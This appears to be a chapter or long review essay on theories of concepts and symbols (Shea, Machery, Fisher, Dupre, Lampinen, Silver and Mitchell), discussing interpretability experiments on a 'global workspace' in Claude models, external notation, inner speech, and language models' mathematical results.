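Machery (2026), in a review also called *Concepts at the Interface*, objects that Shea has not explained what makes some information belong to a label. Machery, who wants psychologists to give up the word "concept", observes that thinking about cats can make him think about poetry. If CAT gives access to everything it can make him think about, it gives access to nearly everything he knows and is no longer a label for anything in particular. Replying that his feelings about poetry are not about cats would not help, because almost anything could be relevant to cats, and it is unclear what it would mean for a motor program to be about them.

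Shea's definition of access suggests a reply. A label has access to information if it can activate representations in other systems and keep them active while those systems work on them. CAT may do this directly for an image of a cat but lead to poetry only by bringing a second label, POETRY, into working memory. If so, a task that occupies working memory should disrupt the path from CAT to poetry more than the path from CAT to an image of a cat. Someone who has read many poems about cats might have a direct link from CAT to poetry. Shea would then have to say that CAT gives this person access to some poetry, which doesn't seem a serious problem for the account.

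The brain's anatomy might also determine which information belongs to a label. Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues propose that everything a person knows about a category connects to a single hub in the anterior temporal lobe. If they are right, the information that belongs to the label CAT is whatever connects to it through that hub. Shea does not commit to this proposal, and if there is no single hub, it will be less clear which information belongs to the label.

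Machery's objection about formal reasoning starts from how Shea identifies concepts. Today's label for cats and tomorrow's may differ physically, but they count as the same concept if they connect to the same store of information, which may change over time as long as it persists. Formal rules, however, depend only on a symbol's form. To infer "some plants are purple" from "lavender is purple" and "lavender is a plant", a system must detect that the same symbol occurs in both premises, and a formal rule can't use the symbols' connections to do this.

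Shea suggested to Machery that labels could keep the same form within one episode of reasoning but not from one episode to the next. Machery asks why labels that can keep their form within an episode could not also keep it across episodes. Perhaps they could, but they would not need to. In algebra, *x* must stand for the same number throughout a problem but can stand for another number in the next. Similarly, a thinker could use one pattern of brain activity for lavender today and another tomorrow, as long as both gave access to the same store. The binding IDs in language models are temporary in this way. Shea would still have to say when an episode ends, since people often return to an argument after a break.

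Shea also claims that labels help with the frame problem, which is how a thinker finds relevant information without searching through everything she knows. Training has already built some judgements of relevance into perceptual and other special systems, so a simulation brings up relevant considerations without a search. Machery replies that the more narrowly a label's information is defined, the less it helps when the relevant fact is not part of that information. A person deciding about lavender may need to remember that her neighbour is allergic to bee stings. Imagining the humming of bees could remind her, but Shea's theory does not guarantee that it will.

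### Testing symbols together with detectors

If thinking depends on both labels and what they call up, an experiment on one will usually measure the other too. Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought alone Make a Complete Game*, make this point against Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' defence of the language of thought. Suppose someone represents "Alice beat Bart at tug-of-war" as BEAT(ALICE, BART, TUG-OF-WAR). According to Oved and colleagues, each of these symbols depends on a procedure for recognising what it stands for, and a neural network could supply that procedure. The whole representation means that an observer of the scene would recognise Alice, Bart, a beating and a tug-of-war, in the right arrangement.

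Oved and colleagues use this to explain why people struggle to say whether a cat with a skunk's brain is a cat or a skunk. The symbols CAT and SKUNK are distinct, but the recognition procedures give no clear answer. Inference also involves more than symbols. Most people conclude that Alice is stronger than Bart and that both are human, although neither follows logically. They rely on their beliefs about the world, and perhaps on imagining Bart being dragged along the ground. Oved and colleagues conclude that graded processes like these will often hide the all-or-nothing behaviour that researchers expect from symbols.

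This could make the language of thought too easy to defend, because its defenders could blame any failure on the recognition procedures. Measuring recognition separately makes this harder to do. If someone identifies Alice, Bart and the winning move correctly 90 per cent of the time each, and the mistakes are independent, even a perfect symbol system would report the whole event correctly only 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A score of 70 per cent would be no evidence against symbols, but a score of 40 per cent would suggest a problem with how the person combines them.

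### Whether language models pass the test

Fisher argues that large language models lack concepts in Shea's sense because they have nothing for a label to connect to. They cannot see, smell or pick lavender, so they cannot simulate doing so. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory for storing knowledge about it. When a chatbot gives sensible advice about planting lavender, it produces a probable continuation of the text, which expresses facts only because people's writing does. She leaves open whether such models can reason abstractly.

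In his reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea declines to make connecting to such systems a condition for having concepts. One could define "concept" to require everything his book describes, including varied stores of information, working memory, a shared playground and control over attention, but then few systems other than people would have concepts. One could also require only that representations combine freely, which might admit young children, some animals and some computer programs. Having concepts in this sense, however, would not guarantee the powerful kind of thinking the book sets out to explain. Shea recommends stating which features one means and what they explain.

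Shea's recommendation makes the dispute easier to test, because a model may have some of these features and lack others. He still thinks current chatbots differ deeply from people, since they do not combine reasoning with simulation as people do. He is less sure than Fisher that they have no sensory representations. A model that has learned from text how similar colours are to one another might be able to run simulations in that space of colours. He also notes that models can take pictures and video as input and connect to robots, though he does not know whether they could fit all this into one coherent representation of a situation.

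### A workspace in a language model

Fisher describes the workings of language models as a black box. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that bear on several of these questions. The researchers were looking for a counterpart to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness is a shared store in the brain whose contents many specialised processes can use. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

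Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for each token in the model's vocabulary. The researchers first calculate

*J* = average of ∂**h**ᶠ/∂**h**

**h** is the activation vector at some layer, and **h**ᶠ is the vector at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in **h** would change **h**ᶠ, and the average covers a thousand prompts. The model normally uses a fixed matrix to turn **h**ᶠ into a score for every token, and the same matrix converts the average into effects on those scores.

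Suppose a layer has two units. Raising the first unit's activation by 0.1 raises the later score for "spider" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another, so on average the score rises twice as much as the activation. Raising the second unit's activation by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1 in one prompt and raises it by 0.1 in the other, so the average effect is zero. These two averages give the direction for "spider", which is (2, 0). An activation that extends far in this direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point, though it may never do so.

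One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the activation's strengths along the directions for "spider" and "ant", so that strengths of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required a similar unstated step, these swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in two models and 54 per cent in a smaller one.

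Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers. If the direction for "spider" had worked only because it already contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The difference suggests that the model used "spider" to find the number of legs. Shea's labels are supposed to work like this, by giving access to information stored elsewhere.

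A label should also give access to more than one fact. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. They tested swaps like this on 16 types of question, covering countries, months, animals and number words. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens may have found the wrong directions for them.

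An experiment with Spanish texts separates detecting a language from using its label especially clearly. The researchers replaced the model's label "Spanish" with "French" while it was reading a question about a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Something in the model was therefore still detecting Spanish correctly, even though the model answered the question about the author as if the passage were in French. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

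Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest of these directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. The workspace also had limited capacity. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the workspace at any point. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole category was present, including words the model had not yet read.

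### What the experiments show about Fisher's premises

Models do seem to have something like long-term memory for facts. The prompts about France did not mention Beijing, so the model must have got it from what training stored in its weights. A single internal change also produced fitting answers to several questions, which would be surprising if the model's sentences merely happened to express facts. This memory differs from a person's, however, because an ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, whereas someone who plants lavender and watches it die will remember that next year.

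Fisher's premise about the senses no longer holds for vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, accepts images, and the lens showed it recognising a picture of a face. But simulation would also require the model to use its visual representations when no picture was present. When Gurnee and colleagues told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the direction for "orange" became active. This shows that the model can keep something in mind during another task, but the direction may have carried only what the model had learned about oranges from text. Fisher's premise still holds for smelling and picking lavender if a model lacks the relevant sensors or a robot arm.

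The evidence for labels also has limits. The lens finds only directions that correspond to single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to write. Heemskerk and Piccinini suggest in *Predication as Structural Representation* that Shea's labels may be the brain's encodings of words, or something close to them. If so, it is reasonable to look for labels through words, though this could still miss labels that have no word. The workspace also accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues did not find the separate specialised systems that workspace theory describes, and the model passes information forward through its layers without the feedback loops of a brain.

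Anthropic was also studying its own models. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, wrote a commentary at the company's invitation, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They report that the study was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer from outside the company, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

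Machery's question about cats and poetry also applies to the models. After reading only the word "shark", the model had "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" active in its workspace. These could be part of what the label for sharks calls up, or separate labels. Removing "shark" and checking whether the others disappeared would help to decide.

The lens also produces only a ranked list of words, so a list containing "dog", "bites" and "man" would fit either of Shea's two scenes. The binding experiments suggest how a model might keep track of who bites whom. To test whether the workspace is involved, researchers could replace "dog" with "cat" in the workspace while a model reads "man bites dog", then ask which animal needs a vet and who should apologise.

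## Words, notation and programs as external symbols

In 1986 David Rumelhart and other neural-network researchers used long multiplication to answer the charge that networks could never explain arithmetic or logic. Their parallel distributed processing models were good at recognising patterns and poor at following rules. The researchers replied that people are too, and that people get round the problem by writing symbols down and then recognising what to do next. Few people can see the answer to 34 × 27 at a glance, for example, but most can work it out with a pencil. Unlike Fodor's symbols and Shea's labels, the most important symbols on this view are outside the head, and a sub-symbolic mind learns to use them as tools.

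### Long multiplication as pattern recognition

Written out, 34 × 27 breaks down into very small steps:

1. Look at 4 and 7 and recall 28. Write 8 and carry 2.
2. Look at 3 and 7, recall 21, add the 2 and write 23. The first row now reads 238.
3. Start a second row with 0, because the 2 in 27 stands for 20.
4. Look at 4 and 2 and write 8, then look at 3 and 2 and write 6. The second row reads 680.
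5. Add the columns from the right. 8 and 0 make 8, 3 and 8 make 11 (write 1 and carry 1), and 2, 6 and 1 make 9. The answer is 918.

Each step of multiplying on paper involves only a few digits. The person needs to know the hundred products of single digits, some simple sums, and where to look next. To recognise the answers directly, they would have to memorise 8,100 products for pairs of two-digit numbers and 810,000 for pairs of three-digit numbers. On paper, the same few facts are enough for numbers of any length, because the page stores the intermediate results. The page also binds each digit to its place value. The 8 in 680 means eighty because of its column, so the person doesn't have to remember which 8 is which.

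A detector could handle most steps of multiplication on paper, since it only has to respond to "4, 7" with "28". But the written digits are separate parts that stay the same from step to step, and the procedure depends only on their shapes and positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a mind must have these properties, while here the person and the paper have them together.

The 1986 account adds that people learn to do without the paper by imagining it. For example, if all A are B and no C are B, one can draw a circle for A inside a larger circle for B, draw a separate circle for C, and see that no A is C. With practice, one can picture the circles instead of drawing them. To show that a network could do something similar, the researchers built two small networks for noughts and crosses. One chose a move from the state of the board, and the other predicted the opponent's reply. When connected,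 they played a whole game without an opponent. But the researchers had designed the connections themselves, so the demonstration does not show that practice would produce such a system.

In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Andrew Lampinen (2026) defends this account and says that people internalise an approximation of the external system. Someone who multiplies 34 by 27 in their head can forget the 238 while working out the 680, which can't happen on paper. They may also gain something the written method lacks, such as a feeling that 9,180 must be wrong because 30 × 30 is only 900.

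### Separate codes for words and meanings

Silver and Mitchell develop a similar view, in which symbols describe and constrain thought, but thought is not made of them. They call the brain activity that encodes a symbol a "symrep" and the activity that encodes what it refers to a "conrep". Reading the word "peach" produces both, while seeing a peach produces the conrep and sometimes the symrep. Each can activate the other, so a symrep works like an entry in an index.

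The conrep is spread widely over the brain. Thinking about a tomato involves an area associated with taste, another that encodes size, and a third that plans hand movements. The patterns are similar enough from person to person that a classifier trained on some people's scans can identify which word someone else is reading. The patterns can also be partly predicted from text. In one study, a model represented each noun only by how often it occurred near 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "run", in a huge collection of text. It correctly matched two nouns it had never encountered to two new brain scans 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

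Silver and Mitchell estimate that the brain takes 250 to 300 milliseconds to get from a word to its meaning. They base this on the gap between two times. Information about a word's length appears after 100 to 150 milliseconds, and recordings identify which word a person is reading most accurately at around 400 milliseconds, which is also when the brain shows surprise at a sentence like "I put the milk in the yellow". Information about meaning also outlasts information about length and is still present at 500 milliseconds, as one would expect if the word served mainly to call up the meaning.

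However, most of these timings come from a study that showed people each noun together with a line drawing of the object. People can recognise an animal in a picture in as little as 150 milliseconds, so some of the early information about meaning may have come from the drawings. Almost any theory would also predict this order of events, because a reader has to see a word before understanding it. And the symbols in question are public words, whereas Fodor's APPLE is a mental symbol that someone could have without knowing the word "apple", so he could say that it belongs to the conrep.

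Silver and Mitchell think reasoning can use either conreps or symreps. A person asked how many marbles two and three make might combine conreps of two small groups, or use symreps to recall that 2 + 3 = 5. If the results differ, the person can look for the mistake. Some tasks allow only one method. People need conreps to imagine how peanut butter would taste on a peach. They need symreps to calculate 1,539 × 20, because nobody has a feeling for exactly 30,780 things. Symreps could also save energy, since sixteen on-off units can encode 65,536 different words, while a conrep involves activity across much of the brain.

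These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that symbols are not the building blocks of thought. If a person works out 1,539 × 20 entirely with symreps, then symbols seem to be the building blocks of thought for that problem. Silver and Mitchell suggest at one point that symreps serve literally as a "language of thought". Their evidence better supports the weaker claim that much thinking does not use symbols.

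They also report an experiment on how symbols might guide learning, in which networks learned to do arithmetic with images of handwritten digits. Networks that also had to output a code for each digit as they read it did better. The code could be arbitrary, with a single 1 whose position identified the digit, or it could show the quantity, with five 1s for the number 5. Networks that used the quantity code found more accurate methods than those that used the arbitrary one, even for combinations of digits they had not seen. By the definition used here, the quantity code is not a symbol, because it resembles what it stands for.

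### Inner speech

People also talk to themselves, for instance when working through a problem under their breath. Silver and Mitchell call this "self-communication" and conjecture that it has become central to human intelligence. The philosopher Eric Margolis considers several possible functions of inner speech in *Some Roles for Language in Concept-Driven Thinking*, a commentary on Shea's book.

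The boldest possibility is that the contents of separate specialised systems can combine only in language. However, some people with severe language impairments can still solve arithmetic and logic problems, which is a difficulty for this view as a general account of thinking. A more modest possibility is that language makes unusual combinations easier. Someone might never think to combine the concepts of being colourless, being green and being an idea, but they can produce the phrase "colourless green ideas" without effort.

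Margolis also suggests that inner speech and imagination may work in a cycle, in which what we say to ourselves changes what we picture, and this in turn changes what we say next. Someone deciding where to plant lavender might say "by the door" to herself, picture it there, notice how narrow the path is, and say "too wide". Words would then be important to thinking even if not every thought is in words.

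### Language models that write and call programs

A language model that writes out its steps works in a similar cycle, since each token it produces becomes part of its input for the next. Writing out steps helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it must produce a token. If it writes "34 × 7 = 238", it can read the 238 back and start again from the first layer, much as a person doing long multiplication reads back the partial results they have written on paper.

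The text might also be only a commentary on a calculation that the network performs in some other way. People do this too, and Silver and Mitchell cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the reasons we give for our actions are often not what caused them. One could test a model by changing its written 238 to 248 before it continues. If it uses the line, it should answer 928. If it still answers 918, either the number came from somewhere else or the model noticed the error and corrected it, and one would have to look at what it wrote next to tell which.

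A model can also delegate the calculation by writing "34 * 27" as a line of code. An ordinary computer runs the code and returns the result as text. The program that passes messages between the model and its tools is called a harness. Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass notes under the door. The harness, on the other side, reads each note, carries out the request and controls what information the expert receives.

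When a model calls a program to multiply numbers, the program does the multiplication outside the network, by applying rules to symbols based on their shape. The network still has to recognise that the problem requires multiplication, write the right expression and use the answer. A pocket calculator can multiply, so these abilities are closer to what philosophers expect of a concept than the ability to multiply is.

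### Whose success is a mathematical proof?

Mathematics ought to favour symbol systems, so Lampinen finds it significant that general-purpose language models have become good at it. He compares two years of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind's system worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. *When machines do math*, in The Indian Express, reports that the system scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. A year later, a Google model that reasoned entirely in ordinary language scored 35, enough for gold. Lampinen concludes that removing the strict symbolic structure improved the results.

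Models have since contributed to research. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The mathematician Levent Alpöge later announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Terence Tao, another mathematician, thought brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Lampinen accepts that such systems probably wrote equations or programs and may have used formal checkers. He thinks this is irrelevant to the question about cognition, just as it is when a mathematician uses a computer, because the intelligence is in seeing which path is worth following.

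Lampinen believes that human mathematicians work like this too. He quotes one of them, Paul Cohen, on the need for "all the intuitive and informal methods of reasoning at one's disposal". He also points to how often people make mistakes. In one of his own studies, people worked through examples of a simple algebraic structure and then did little better than chance on questions about its general rules. Professional mathematicians publish mistaken proofs. He argues that such errors would be surprising if human reasoning were built on symbol manipulation.

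Neither argument is decisive. The 2025 models differed from the 2024 system in many ways besides not using Lean, so the comparison does not isolate Lean's effect. A mind with good symbols but a small working memory would also make mistakes. And the absence of formal symbols outside a model does not show that it has none inside. The binding experiments suggest that it may have something like them.

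The psychologist Gary Marcus draws the opposite lesson from recent systems. He has long advocated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic programs. His article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* argues that symbolic AI plays an important part whenever a model calls code. His main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose harness became public by accident in March 2026. He describes one file of more than 3,000 lines as largely a set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He also counts DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of the 2024 Olympiad system, as a neurosymbolic success. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) presents such combinations as the most promising route to AI that reasons robustly.

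In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a comparison in which a hybrid system used nearly a hundred times less energy than language models, though he concedes the hybrid was built for one purpose. Other researchers expect hand-built components to hold systems back. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who says adding a symbolic element "is probably a mistake".

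Marcus is right that these products contain a great deal of symbolic code, but the amount of code is a poor measure of how much it contributes. An Infobae column reports an estimate that 98.4 per cent of Claude Code's program is infrastructure around a simple loop. That figure leaves out the network, whose knowledge is in its weights rather than in lines of code. According to the column, the infrastructure manages permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. An expert system of the 1980s, by contrast, had a specialist's knowledge written into its rules.

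For proofs, it would help to know how often the model fails. A checker like Lean only has to catch mistakes if one attempt in three is correct, but its selection explains much of the success if only one in a million is. After OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed neither the failure rate nor how the system used Lean. He thought the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data". Until companies publish such details, we can't tell from their results how much of the success is due to the network.

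### What it takes to use a public symbol

Dupre (2022), in *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind*, argues that a mind without internal symbols could not learn to use external ones. His main target is the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds that public language extends a pattern-recognising mind without changing how it works. In one of Clark's examples, chimpanzees learned to associate one token with pairs of identical objects and another with pairs of different objects, and could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation. According to Clark, the tokens gave the chimpanzees something visible to attend to in place of an abstract relation.

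Dupre replies that the structure of a language is not visible or audible. English speakers say "I could not run" and "I did not run", but never "I ran not". The rule depends on whether a verb is an auxiliary, like "could", or a main verb, like "ran", and nothing in the sound reliably marks the difference. "Can" is an auxiliary in "I can swim" and a main verb in "I can tuna". Learners must therefore classify each verb before they can apply the rule. Children even produce structures they have not heard. In one study, a third of the English-speaking children tested said things like "Who do you think who is in the box?" English-speaking adults do not say this, although German allows a similar construction. Dupre concludes that learners impose structure on what they hear, and that this requires internal symbols and rules.

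One can doubt that people follow such rules exactly. By the rules of English, "Bulldogs bulldogs bulldogs fight fight fight" is a sentence about bulldogs that are fought by other bulldogs. Christiansen and Chater deny that it is English, because speakers accept it only after someone has explained how it works. Dupre answers that the sentence follows from a rule for relative clauses that everyone accepts, whether or not speakers can process it. The external-symbol view suggests that perhaps people can make sense of the sentence only by working through it step by step with the words in front of them, as they do with long multiplication.

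Dupre's objection is weaker for written arithmetic than for grammar. The shapes of digits and the positions of columns are visible, and a teacher can demonstrate the procedure. A learner needs a good detector to respond to a 7 in the same way wherever it appears, but does not need an internal copy of the whole calculation.

Language models provide the best reply to Dupre's argument that networks only approximate grammatical rules and break down on unfamiliar cases. Dupre cites an early network that gave "leefloag" as the past tense of the made-up verb "smeej". Later models learned far more. They start with random weights, but training on text gives them mechanisms for verb agreement and for questions in which a word has moved. A learner may not need the right categories in advance, because a rough distinction between two kinds of verb could slightly improve its predictions, and training could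 then sharpen that distinction.

This reply requires defenders of external symbols to accept that learning a public language can create something like symbols inside the learner. Dupre says that if a network contains repeatable representations and rules, he will count it as an implementation of a symbol system, so it would not refute him. Dennett proposed a version of the reply, which Dupre sets aside for that reason. The reply also doesn't explain the children's questions, and models learn from far more text than any child hears. It does show that internal structure could come from public language, even if using the language well depends on having that structure.

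### Who or what has the concept?

Working on paper extends what a person can do with a concept but does not supply the concept. Someone who understands that 34 × 27 gives the number of chairs in 27 rows of 34 still understands this without a pencil. Someone who follows the steps without knowing what they are for also gets 918 on paper, but lacks that understanding. This suggests that even if a model can solve a problem only by writing out its steps, the concepts do not belong to the network together with its text.

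Large numbers are a partial exception. Without some notation, it is hard to see how anyone could distinguish 30,780 things from 30,781 in thought. But a person who has learned the notation can think about the number without paper, by imagining or silently saying the numeral. Researchers can make the same comparison for models by preventing a network from writing. If it can still use an idea in new combinations, the written steps were an aid; if not, the ability belongs at most to the network and its text together. Even then, the text alone is not enough, which researchers could show by giving the same half-finished solution to a weaker model that can't continue it.

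A person can wonder whether quarks have parts while knowing very little about quarks, because physicists' use of the word settles what it refers to. If a language model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, that community partly determines what the model's concepts are about. But even if reference depends on others, an individual mind or network has to recombine concepts itself, as a gardener does with LAVENDER and FRONT DOOR when she thinks of planting lavender by the front door.

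After OpenAI's model produced its answer to the 1946 problem, nine outside mathematicians checked the construction and wrote it up. The Indian Express reports that Will Sawin of Princeton then improved the result. None of them needed to know anything about the activations that had produced the answer, because the model had expressed it in their notation.
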